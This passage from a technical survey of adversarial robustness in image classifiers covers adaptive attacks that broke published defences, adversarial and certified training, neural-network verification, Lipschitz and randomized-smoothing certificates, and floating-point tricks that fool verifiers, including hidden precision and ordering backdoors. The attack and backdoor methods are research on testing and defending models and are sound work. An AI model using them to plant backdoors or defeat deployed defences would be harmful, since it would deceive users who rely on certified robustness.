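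Boundary Attack, published in 2018, needs only the network's final label. It starts from an image that the network already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves it towards the original photograph in small, partly random steps, rejecting any step that restores the right label. The image travels along the decision boundary and ends up close to the original. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that attacks of this kind can match gradient attacks if they run long enough. Attacks transferred from another network are a weaker test, because even the best typically succeed less than half the time and so can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

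### Why each defence needs its own attack

By 2020, researchers had taken the earlier failures seriously. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then chose thirteen recent defences from leading conferences and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. (They picked the thirteen to cover different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how often published defences fail.)

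One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps between flat steps, and the gradient on one step gives no information about the next. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when combined with adversarial training, after testing with short gradient attacks and with attacks transferred from a separately trained copy. Tramèr and colleagues recovered the overall slope of the loss by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image at each step of their attack. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training alone would have achieved.

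Another defence was a detector that added random noise to each input and rejected it if the class scores changed in an unusual way. It caught 71.4% of attacks in its designers' tests. It could recognise Carlini–Wagner examples because they lie so close to the decision boundary that noise easily changes their label, and PGD examples because their confidence is abnormally high. Better gradients would not have been enough to evade it, so Tramèr and colleagues changed the attack's goal. They took an ordinary photograph from another class and searched for a perturbation that reproduced its scores. The resulting examples fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught at most 17% of them, or none once the attack also averaged over the noise.

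A third defence combined several networks, and its output varied so much that it misclassified unmodified images 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same image repeatedly until the answer was wrong.

All of these attacks used known techniques. The designers' most common mistake had been to test a new defence with an attack that had broken an earlier one, without adapting it. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic procedure can replace an attack designed for the particular defence. Standard suites such as AutoAttack, which appeared the same year, are therefore best treated as a minimum test.

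### The cost of adversarial training

Adversarial training remained the main defence that withstood adaptive attacks, and *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it that way. The same paper notes that it scales poorly to large models and that robustness to one kind of perturbation does not carry over to others. Much of the computation goes into the attack. With seven PGD steps, each batch needs eight gradient computations, seven for the attack and one for the update, whereas ordinary training needs one.

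*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that longer adversarial training can also make a network less robust on new images, an effect it called robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the error under PGD on test images fell to 43.2% soon after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while the error on the training images kept falling. On ImageNet at 4/255, the error rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. With ordinary training, networks usually keep improving on new images, or at least do not get worse, when training continues after they have fitted the training set.

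This cast doubt on several years of apparent progress. TRADES, a popular refinement that balances clean accuracy against robustness, had a reported error of 43.4%, which seemed a large improvement on plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues matched it by stopping plain PGD training early. When they trained TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Both of the good scores were taken at the point in training with the lowest error on the test images, which makes them look somewhat better than they should. Penalties on large weights and various ways of altering the training images did no better than early stopping, and only adding unlabelled images sometimes improved on it.

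Going back to a one-step attack saves computation because it needs only two gradient computations per batch. Training with it can work about as well as PGD training until robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly disappears partway through. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting, and Rice and colleagues treat it as separate from the slower decline they studied. Wong, Rice and Kolter identified it in 2020 and proposed starting the one-step attack from a random point. Others changed the attack or penalised unstable gradients, but the collapse kept recurring in new forms.

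Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined this collapse in plain one-step training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch (one pass through the training data), while the network still resisted the one-step attack. Pan then saved the network every 100 batches and found that, between two of these checkpoints, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11% and clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Before the drop, the one-step attack and PGD pushed images in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.82. Afterwards the cosine was 0.00, so the training examples no longer resembled the perturbations that a strong attacker would choose.

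Pan also kept a running average of the network's weights, whose robustness stayed between 44% and 46% throughout this period. On a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Training follows the slope of the loss, which is nearly flat in this direction, so it does little to push the weights back once they start to drift.

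The remedy is to measure accuracy under PGD on 1,000 held-out images after each epoch and, if it has dropped more than eight percentage points below its best value, reset the weights to their running average. Pan combined this with a one-step method that also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. The combination reached 50.45% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 50.49% for PGD training with averaged weights. A run took 1.05 hours, about half as long as PGD training. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, it scored 27.15%, compared with 26.90% for PGD training with averaged weights.

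The evidence for the reset is weaker than it appears from these scores. Pan's method collapsed in two of four CIFAR-10 runs without the reset and in none of four with it, but the reset was triggered in only one of those last four. Pan calculates that four clean runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%. On CIFAR-100 the reset was never triggered, so it did not contribute to the method's score there. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. With the same random seed, final accuracy was 50.61% with a limit of eight points and 7.94% with a limit of ten, because the higher limit delayed the reset by one epoch, when the average had already begun to deteriorate.

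The reset also fails on plain one-step training, where Pan measured the drift. The running average survives the first collapse but eventually drifts too, and a version of the rule with no limit on resets triggered 68 times in 100 epochs. In another run, the check did not detect the failure because accuracy under PGD stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared.

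## 2017 to 2026: proving robustness by bounding the network

Robust accuracy measured by attack falls when someone designs a better attack. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) recounts that when Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published defences in 2020, they found lower robust accuracy than reported for 48 of them. Repeated failures like these led some researchers to look for proofs, which cover every perturbation in the budget, including those that no existing attack would find.

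For an image x, the quantity to work out is the lowest margin that any allowed perturbation can produce:

min over |δ| ≤ ε of margin(x + δ).

If the minimum is positive, no allowed perturbation changes the label. A verifier either calculates this minimum exactly or finds a lower bound on it. A verifier is sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can settle every case given enough time.

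### Exact verification

Most of the networks in this work use ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we fix which units are active (have positive input), the network is linear, and linear programming finds the lowest margin quickly. But n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns of active and inactive, which can be too many to check.

Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, made exact verification practical for some small networks. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, to handle ReLU units, and splits a unit into active and inactive cases only when necessary. Katz and colleagues tested it on ACAS Xu, 45 networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLU units, which allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. *The 7th International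 Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* reports that the original runs took from seconds to days and that some never finished (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026). Other exact verifiers, such as MIPVerify, give each unit a variable that is 0 or 1 and pass the problem to a general-purpose optimiser.

Exact verification is NP-hard because any 3-SAT logic puzzle can be turned into a network. Solving a 3-SAT puzzle means choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. For the clause "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Adding up one such unit per clause counts the failures. A second total adds up ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) for each variable a, which for inputs between 0 and 1 is zero only when a is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input in that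 range makes both totals zero. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known algorithm does. The verification competition includes 100 networks built on this idea. Their designer knows the right answers in advance, so the networks also help catch bugs in verifiers.

### Interval and linear bounds

Verifiers that need less computation are incomplete. The one that needs the least, interval bound propagation (IBP), is the method from the start of this report that tracks only the range of each value. If the inputs to a linear layer have centres c and may each vary by up to r, its outputs have centres Wc + b and may vary by up to |W|r, where W holds the weights, |W| their absolute values and b the constants. IBP then applies the ReLU to both ends of each range.

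Consider an image with two pixels, x = (0.6, 0.2), and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The network has two hidden units,

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂),

and its margin is 2h₁ − h₂ + 0.5. Without a perturbation, h₁ is 0.4, h₂ is 0.8 and the margin is 0.5.

Within the budget, x₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, so h₁ lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and h₂ between 0.6 and 1.0. Interval bounds combine the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives a margin of 2 × 0.2 − 1.0 + 0.5 = −0.1, so the proof fails. But no single image produces both values, because h₁ is 0.2 only when x₁ is 0.5, and h₂ is 1.0 only when x₁ is 0.7.

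Linear bounds avoid this by keeping each value as a formula in the pixels. Both units stay active throughout the budget, so the ReLUs change nothing and the margin is

2(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.5 = x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5.

Its true minimum is 0.1, at x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.3. Because this is positive, no allowed perturbation changes the label.

When a unit can be either active or inactive, its output is no longer a linear function of its input. CROWN, a method from 2018, encloses it between two straight lines. If the input z runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

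αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier works backwards from the margin. It replaces each unit with its lower line if the unit raises the margin and its upper line if the unit reduces it, until it has a linear formula in the pixels that the margin cannot fall below.

The choice of slope can decide whether the proof succeeds. Move the image in the example to (0.2, 0.1), where the margin is 0.4. Now x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.3, so h₁ may be active or inactive, while h₂ is still always active. The lower bound on the margin is

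2α(x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂) + 0.5.

With α = 0 or α = 1, its lowest value is 0, so neither slope proves robustness. With α = ½, the first pixel cancels out and leaves 0.5 − 2x₂, which is never below 0.1. A later version, α-CROWN, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as an attack searches for a bad perturbation.

### Branch and bound

In larger networks, even the best slopes often leave the lower bound below zero. Branch and bound then picks a unit that could be active or inactive and splits the problem into those two cases. Each case has one fewer unit to approximate, so its bounds are tighter. The verifier discards every case whose lower bound is positive and splits the others again. It stops when no case remains, when it finds a perturbation that changes the label, or when it runs out of time. The number of cases can still double with every split, but a good verifier discards most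 of them early.

A split helps only if the bound uses the condition that defines each case. If a verifier splits on h₁ in the last example, the margin is x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5 in the active case and 0.5 − x₁ − x₂ in the inactive case. Over the full range of pixel values, both formulas can reach zero, but only at points outside their own case. The first does so at (0.1, 0.2), where h₁ is inactive, and the second at (0.3, 0.2), where h₁ is active. Adding the condition x₁ ≥ x₂ to the active case and x₁ ≤ x₂ to the inactive case raises both minima to 0.1. β-CROWN builds such conditions into the linear bounds, which lets a graphics processor handle many cases at once without calling a separate optimiser for each.

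The verifier α,β-CROWN combines these methods and won the 2026 competition, in which thirteen tools took part. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, and the best tool on each set received 100 points. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344 out of 2,400 and settled 94% of the problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points and 3,108 problems settled. Its two developers made it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT was third with 1,813.6 points.

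SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, ran a PGD attack and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without branching. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs. The gap in proofs somewhat overstates the value of branching, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and several problem sets excluded images that CROWN alone could verify.

A problem can be settled by finding a counterexample as well as by proving robustness, so the 94% does not measure how robust the networks are. A network's size is also a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The largest in the competition, VGG-16, has 138 million parameters, but some of its problems let only a single pixel change. The two vision transformers have at most 76,000 parameters, and their perturbation budget was 1/255. Ladner and colleagues also counted wrong answers and missing counterexamples, each of which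 lost a tool 150 points, while a right answer earned ten. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94 such errors and α,β-CROWN had one. Ladner and colleagues listed none for Vibecheck or PyRAT.

### Training networks to be provable

Better verifiers have done little to help certify adversarially trained networks. Melis and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 for a budget of 2/255. It kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, but their verifier could not prove any of the first ten images safe within 1,000 seconds each, the same result as at 8/255. Certified training makes networks easier to verify by calculating the training loss from the lowest margins that a verifier's bounds allow. This gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, whereas adversarial training gives a lower bound because it calculates the loss at a perturbation that an attack has found.

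Training with plain intervals, the loosest bounds, has produced better networks than training with tighter relaxations, as De Palma (2026) notes in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, even though tighter bounds are closer to the true worst case. One reason is that the interval loss changes smoothly as the weights change. With tighter methods, the loss can jump, for example when a small change in a unit's range switches its lower line from slope 0 to slope 1, and gradient descent works poorly when the loss jumps.

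The other reason is that training on intervals makes them tighter. In the two-pixel example, raising x₁ by one unit raises the margin by 2 through h₁ and lowers it by 1 through h₂. The true effect is 1, but interval bounds give 3 because they ignore the cancellation. A network trained on the interval loss learns to avoid weights whose effects cancel, so its interval bounds are nearly exact. This probably also explains some of the lost accuracy, since the network may have needed those weights to classify clean images.

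Most recent methods mix the two kinds of loss. The simplest, MTL-IBP, minimises

(1 − w) · (loss under attack) + w · (interval loss).

The mixture no longer bounds the worst case, but the certificates are still valid because a verifier computes them after training.

Two methods from 2026 also use an adversarially trained "teacher" network to train a new one. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the new network to match the teacher's internal features, and Melis and colleagues' AD-CERT trains it to give the teacher's output probabilities even on perturbed images. AD-CERT combines this with the interval loss. Melis and colleagues tried weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 for that loss on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered the weight, clean accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

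The table shows CIFAR-10 results in per cent, with ℓ∞ budgets. All the networks are seven-layer convolutional ReLU networks except SortNet, which has a special design described below. Konstantin Kaulen trained the networks in the fourth and fifth rows for the verification competition, and the wide version has more channels per layer.

| Training method | 2/255 clean | 2/255 certified | 8/255 clean | 8/255 certified |
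|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only (IBP) | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 | 64.60 | 55.13 | 35.52 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen | 83.54 | 66.04 | 57.19 | 35.49 |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen, wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 57.74 | 34.60 |
| SortNet | 67.72 | 56.94 | 54.84 | 40.39 |

At 2/255, the newer methods have improved certified accuracy by about ten points over plain interval training, and clean accuracy by more. At 8/255, clean accuracy has risen by up to nine points, but certified accuracy for ReLU networks has stayed between 34% and 36%.

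Differences of a point or less between methods mean little. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own setup and teacher, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, almost five points below De Palma's figure. They acknowledge that more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

For Kaulen's wide network at 2/255, α,β-CROWN reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on 14.33% of the images, so the network's robust accuracy is known only to be between 60.28% and 74.61%. The narrower network's is between 66.04% and 72.62%, so nobody knows which of the two is more robust. Across Kaulen's six networks, including two for TinyImageNet, the unfinished runs took almost 35 days of computing.

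### Certificates from Lipschitz constants

One can also bound how fast the network's scores change anywhere, without examining each image separately. A function f has Lipschitz constant L if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · |x − x′|

for every pair of inputs. If the scores satisfy this in the ℓ2 norm, no perturbation shorter than

margin(x) / (√2 · L)

can change the label. The √2 is there because the margin is a difference between two scores. When the scores move a distance d in total, the margin falls fastest if one score drops by d/√2 and the other rises by the same amount, so it can fall by at most √2 · d. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) checks this on recorded scores, where the ratio never exceeded 1.414. If L bounds the margin itself, the √2 disappears. The cat photograph from the start of this report, with a margin of 0.9, would be safe against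 any ℓ2 perturbation shorter than about 0.64 if L were 1.

Calculating L exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer networks, as Khan and colleagues point out, so people usually bound it by multiplying together a limit for each layer. The product is often much too large. In the two-pixel example, changing each pixel by at most t can move each hidden unit by 2t, and moving each hidden unit by s can move the margin by 3s, so the product is 6. At x = (0.6, 0.2), where the margin is 0.5, this certifies a radius of 0.5/6, or about 0.083, which is too small to prove robustness at a budget of 0.1. The margin's true constant is 4, which certifies 0.125. Szegedy and colleagues multiplied AlexNet's layer limits in 2013 and got about 790,000, so a margin of 0.9 would certify a radius of about a millionth.

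The usual remedy is to build the network so that no layer can enlarge the difference between two inputs, which keeps L at 1 or below. SortNet does this for the ℓ∞ norm, so a perturbation of size ε can move each score by at most ε and the margin by at most 2ε. Its certified accuracy of 40.39% is the highest in the table at 8/255, but at 2/255 it is about nine points behind the best ReLU network. For ℓ2 budgets, the main methods are Lipschitz networks of this kind and randomized smoothing, which averages a network's answers over random noise.

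A Lipschitz check takes milliseconds per image once L is known, but it is valid only if L is a true upper bound on how fast the network's output can change. Khan and colleagues train their networks to respect a chosen constant by sampling noisy copies of the training images and penalising violations. They describe the resulting robustness as empirical, since the samples could miss points where the output changes faster than the constant allows.

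Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, use the margin to reject suspicious inputs instead of certifying labels. A small perturbation that changes the label cannot move the input far past the decision boundary, so the new margin must be small, and a detector can reject every input with a small margin. With a proven L, this catches every successful attack within the budget. On an ordinary network, they had to estimate L near each input, and the guarantee then covered only some of the attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, one of their detectors also rejected 93.6% of clean CIFAR-10 images on an ordinary network and 32.2% on an adversarially trained one.

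### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

Nearly all of these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers. But computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after each operation. With 32-bit numbers, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 0 because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while 64-bit numbers give the correct answer, 1. The result also depends on the order of operations, which can vary with the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together.

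Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that an attacker can exploit rounding to find adversarial examples for images certified as robust. They dimmed an image until the verifier MIPVerify only just certified it. They then used the verifier to find the allowed perturbation with the lowest margin, which was barely above zero. They made random changes of up to 0.0000002 to the pixels and kept those that lowered the computed margin, until rounding errors pushed it below zero. The attack worked on certified images from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

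Such images sit at the edge of what the verifier will certify, but Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) demonstrated a more serious problem in *No Soundness in the Real World* by hiding backdoors in a digit classifier. One backdoor computes a sum like the one above and changes the network's answers depending on the result. The network was right on 98.11% of test images at one precision and 0.11% at the other. Another backdoor depends on the order of addition. With PyTorch on a graphics processor, accuracy was 0.11% when the network classified one image at a time and 98.11% when it classified ten together. All the verifiers they tested, including β-CROWN, missed the precision backdoor and the hardest of three order backdoors, though no environment they tried triggered that order backdoor.

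These backdoors require an attacker who can choose the weights. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested three normally trained image networks with Lipschitz certificates and found false certificates only at radii below about 0.000002. At commonly used perturbation budgets, a search among ordinary 8-bit images refuted none. He then altered the networks by adding very large constants to the last hidden layer and subtracting their effect in the output layer. In real arithmetic the two very nearly cancel, so the certificates do not change, but in floating point they leave large rounding errors. The altered MNIST network still had 98.33% accuracy, and the search refuted 24 of its 9,549 certificates. On CIFAR-10 it refuted 370, or 7.9%. A real-number proof is therefore reasonable evidence of robustness for a network that its user trained,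 but much weaker evidence for one from an untrusted supplier.

Rounding also complicates the verification competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the problem's limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could both count as right when one proved a property and the other refuted it. The 2026 rules require the perturbed input to respect its limits exactly. A tool still gets its points if the network's output misses the condition for a counterexample by at most 0.0001, but that result does not count against another tool's proof.

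There are several repairs, each with a drawback. A verifier can round its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up at every step. Szász and colleagues prove that, for intervals, the resulting bounds hold for the deployed network if the verifier uses the same order of operations and the same rounding rules, but can fail if the order is unknown or varies. This rounding can also make the bounds too loose to be useful. Murray tested a verifier of this kind, GPUPoly, on CIFAR-10. In real arithmetic, 41.26% of the images were both correctly classified and certified. With an allowance for 32-bit rounding that Murray considers too favourable to the tool, 3.00% were.

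Murray's own repair adds a term to the Lipschitz check, which becomes

margin(x) > L · ε + E,

where E limits how far rounding can move the margin, both at x and at every input within the budget. For a CIFAR-10 network of plain fully connected layers, at a small ℓ2 budget of 0.141, certified accuracy fell from 35.95% to 16.96%. Measuring the network's actual values in a 64-bit run gave a tighter E and brought it back to 27.52%. On MNIST the loss was under a quarter of a point. With 64-bit arithmetic the repair cost nothing, and with 16-bit arithmetic it certified no images at all. Murray checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the program that produced these figures has no such proof, and the theory does not yet cover fused operations or specialised hardware.

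Jia and Rinard suggest avoiding floating point by using quantized networks, whose values are whole numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) discusses the more direct approach of verifying the program that runs the network, usually written in C, instead of the mathematical function the program is meant to compute. So far this works only for small networks. According to Murray, the largest network in one benchmark for such tools has 170,000 parameters, and the tools solve few of the benchmark's problems.

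## 2018 to 2026: proving robustness by averaging over random noise

In 2018, no layer-by-layer verifier could handle a network large enough to classify ImageNet photographs. Randomized smoothing avoids this limit by proving robustness for a different classifier. That classifier makes many copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each one, runs the network on them, and returns the most common label.

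Write f for the network, or base classifier. The smoothed classifier is

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + η) = c ),

where η is Gaussian noise that changes each pixel value independently, with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. An attacker who adds a perturbation δ moves the centre of the cloud of noisy copies from x to x + δ. If δ is much shorter than σ, the two clouds nearly coincide, so the vote can hardly change, however erratic f is. The proof has to establish how much the vote can change for a δ of a given length.

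### From differential privacy to an exact radius

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues gave the first proof of this kind in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018). Differential privacy adds randomness to a computation on a database so that changing one record barely affects the distribution of results. Lecuyer and colleagues treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records. In the simplest case, a perturbation within the budget can multiply or divide the average score of any class by at most some factor k. If the top class averages 0.9 and no other class more than 0.1, the worst perturbation lowers the top score to 0.9/k and raises another to 0.1k, so the label cannot change as long as k is below 3. For a given budget, more noise makes k smaller.

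This was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, but its guarantees were weak. Its certified accuracy was 16% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, according to *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022). Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that can be proved from the vote alone, and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 49%.

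The argument starts from an image x whose noisy copies the network labels "cat" with probability p. The goal is to find how low that probability can fall after an attacker adds δ to x. The answer has to hold for every possible network that labels noisy copies of x "cat" with probability p, so it is calculated for the one that labels noisy copies of x + δ "cat" least often.

The opponent has to label enough points "cat" to make up a share p of the original cloud, while covering as little as possible of the shifted one. The best way is to start with the points that are rarest in the shifted cloud relative to the original. (This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about statistical tests.) For a point z, the ratio of the two densities is

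exp( (δ·(z − x) − |δ|²/2) / σ² ).

The only part of the ratio that depends on z is δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The ratio grows with that distance, so the opponent labels everything up to some cut-off distance t "cat" and everything beyond it something else. The worst possible network is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to the perturbation.

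The rest needs only one dimension, because the noise along any single direction is an ordinary Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Let Φ(u) be the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below u, and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. Around x, the share of "cat" is Φ(t/σ). This must equal p, so t = σΦ⁻¹(p). The perturbation moves the centre of the cloud a distance |δ| towards the cut-off, which lowers the share to

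Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − |δ|/σ ).

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means that |δ| must be less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16, so no ℓ2 perturbation shorter than R can change the smoothed label. A perturbation of length 1 could lower the share of "cat" from 99% to 63% at worst.

Because the opponent's network could exist, nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone. Proving one requires a higher p, a larger σ or more information about the network.

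*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a shorter proof based on a Lipschitz constant. If p(x) is the smoothed probability of a class, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) can change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the network. With σ = 0.5 it falls by at most 2 per unit, so the input must move at least 1.16 for it to fall from 2.33 to zero, where p is one half. Microsoft's *Provable guarantees come to the rescue to break attack-defense cycle* traces the idea to the Weierstrass transform, a nineteenth-century method that smooths any bounded function by averaging it over Gaussian noise.

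### Sampling, confidence and abstention

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their procedure labels 100 noisy copies and picks the most common label. It then labels n new copies, usually 100,000, and counts how many receive that label. The count needs new copies because a label chosen for being the most common in a sample tends to be overrepresented in that sample.

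The procedure uses the count to calculate a lower confidence bound on p, which exceeds the true value with probability at most α, usually 0.001. If the bound is above one half, the procedure returns the label and the corresponding radius; otherwise it abstains. If 99,000 of 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.989, and with σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.145, compared with 1.163 if p were known to be 0.99. If 99 of 100 agree, the bound is 0.911 and the radius about 0.67.

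Even when all n copies agree, the bound is only α^(1/n), because a true p equal to that would produce a unanimous vote with probability α. For 100,000 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.99993, so R cannot exceed about 3.8σ. With 10,000 copies the limit is 3.2σ, and with a million it is still only 4.3σ. For σ = 0.25 and 100,000 copies, the limit is 0.95, which is why certified accuracy at that noise level is exactly zero at a radius of 1.

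Using one half as the threshold also loses some certificates. With several classes the exact radius is

(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ),

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the top two classes. If these are 45% and 10%, and σ is 0.5, the label is safe up to 0.29, but the standard procedure abstains because it assumes that all the remaining votes could go to one rival.

Labelling an image takes far fewer noisy copies than certifying it. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds to label an image with 100 copies and 110 seconds to certify one with 100,000. The labelling procedure abstains when the vote is too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause an abstention with a perturbation slightly shorter than R that brings the vote close to a tie, because the certificate guarantees only that the majority label stays the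 same.

*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a deterministic alternative, argues that even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing this chance takes many more samples. Whether 0.1% is acceptable depends on the application, but the claim about samples seems overstated. With the same 100,000 samples, lowering the chance (α) from 0.1% to 0.0001% reduces the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to 3.6σ, and Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy depended little on α.

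### Training for the vote

The proof holds for any network, but the radius is useful only if the network labels noisy copies of an image correctly. An ordinary network rarely does, because its training images contained no such noise. Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise with the same σ to their training images.

Salman and colleagues added adversarial training, with perturbations chosen to fool the vote. If F(z) is the probability that the network gives the correct class for input z, their attack looks for an x′ near x that maximises

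−log( (1/m) Σᵢ F(x′ + ηᵢ) )

over m noisy copies. An earlier attack had averaged the losses −log F of the separate copies, and it worked poorly. Suppose F is 0.9 for one copy and 0.001 for another. Lowering the 0.001 to 0.00001 raises the average loss by 2.3 but reduces the average probability by only 0.0005. The earlier attack could thus spend its effort on copies that the network already got wrong.

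On CIFAR-10, the new training raised certified accuracy from 43% to 58% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and from 22% to 38% at a radius of 1. On ImageNet, it raised certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5. The certification procedure was unchanged, so the whole gain came from better base classifiers. Standard adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably smaller certificates, because it does not prepare the network for noise.

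### Removing the noise first

In 2020 Hadi Salman and others put a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, so that f(x + η) became classify(denoise(x + η)). The certificate still holds, because the proof allows any f. But their denoisers were not very good, and certified accuracy on ImageNet was only 33% at a radius of 0.5.

Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion model instead, which learns to generate images by removing different amounts of noise from training images. They combined an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, so they needed no new training, only a formula to match σ to the right noise level. Certified accuracy on ImageNet reached 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, 14 percentage points above the previous best.

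A diffusion model normally works in hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues ran it once per noisy copy. This took much less computation and gave more accurate labels. Each step of the usual process adds a little fresh noise and then fills in plausible detail, so the result can be a sharp picture of the wrong object. When they tried a sampler that adds no fresh noise, several steps did better than one. At σ = 1.0 on CIFAR-10, one classifier's accuracy rose from 35.8% to 53.8%, but this took 35 runs of the diffusion model per copy.

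Training the diffusion model on many noise levels improved accuracy even at a single level. On CIFAR-10 images denoised from σ = 0.5, classification accuracy was 72.3% with a diffusion model trained on the full range of noise and 60.1% with one trained only at σ = 0.5. Extra data also helped, since the best classifiers had trained on larger image collections. But a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10 and then fine-tuned on denoised images still reached 63.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, close to the best classifier's 65.5%.

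The method was weaker at large radii. At a radius of 3 on ImageNet, it certified 13.1% of images, compared with 23.4% for the best earlier method. Carlini and colleagues suspect that when the noise is very strong, even a single denoising step generates content from another class.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, addressed this weakness by using gradient steps to adjust the random noise added to each training image until the denoised image was as misleading as possible, then training the classifier on the result. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, instead trained one network in place of a separate denoiser and classifier. It learns to give noisy versions of the same image similar internal representations,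 so it can classify a noisy copy in a single pass without producing a clean picture.

The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, by ℓ2 radius.

| Method | Noisy copies | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 100,000 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 |
| Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| Lei and colleagues | 100,000 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 |
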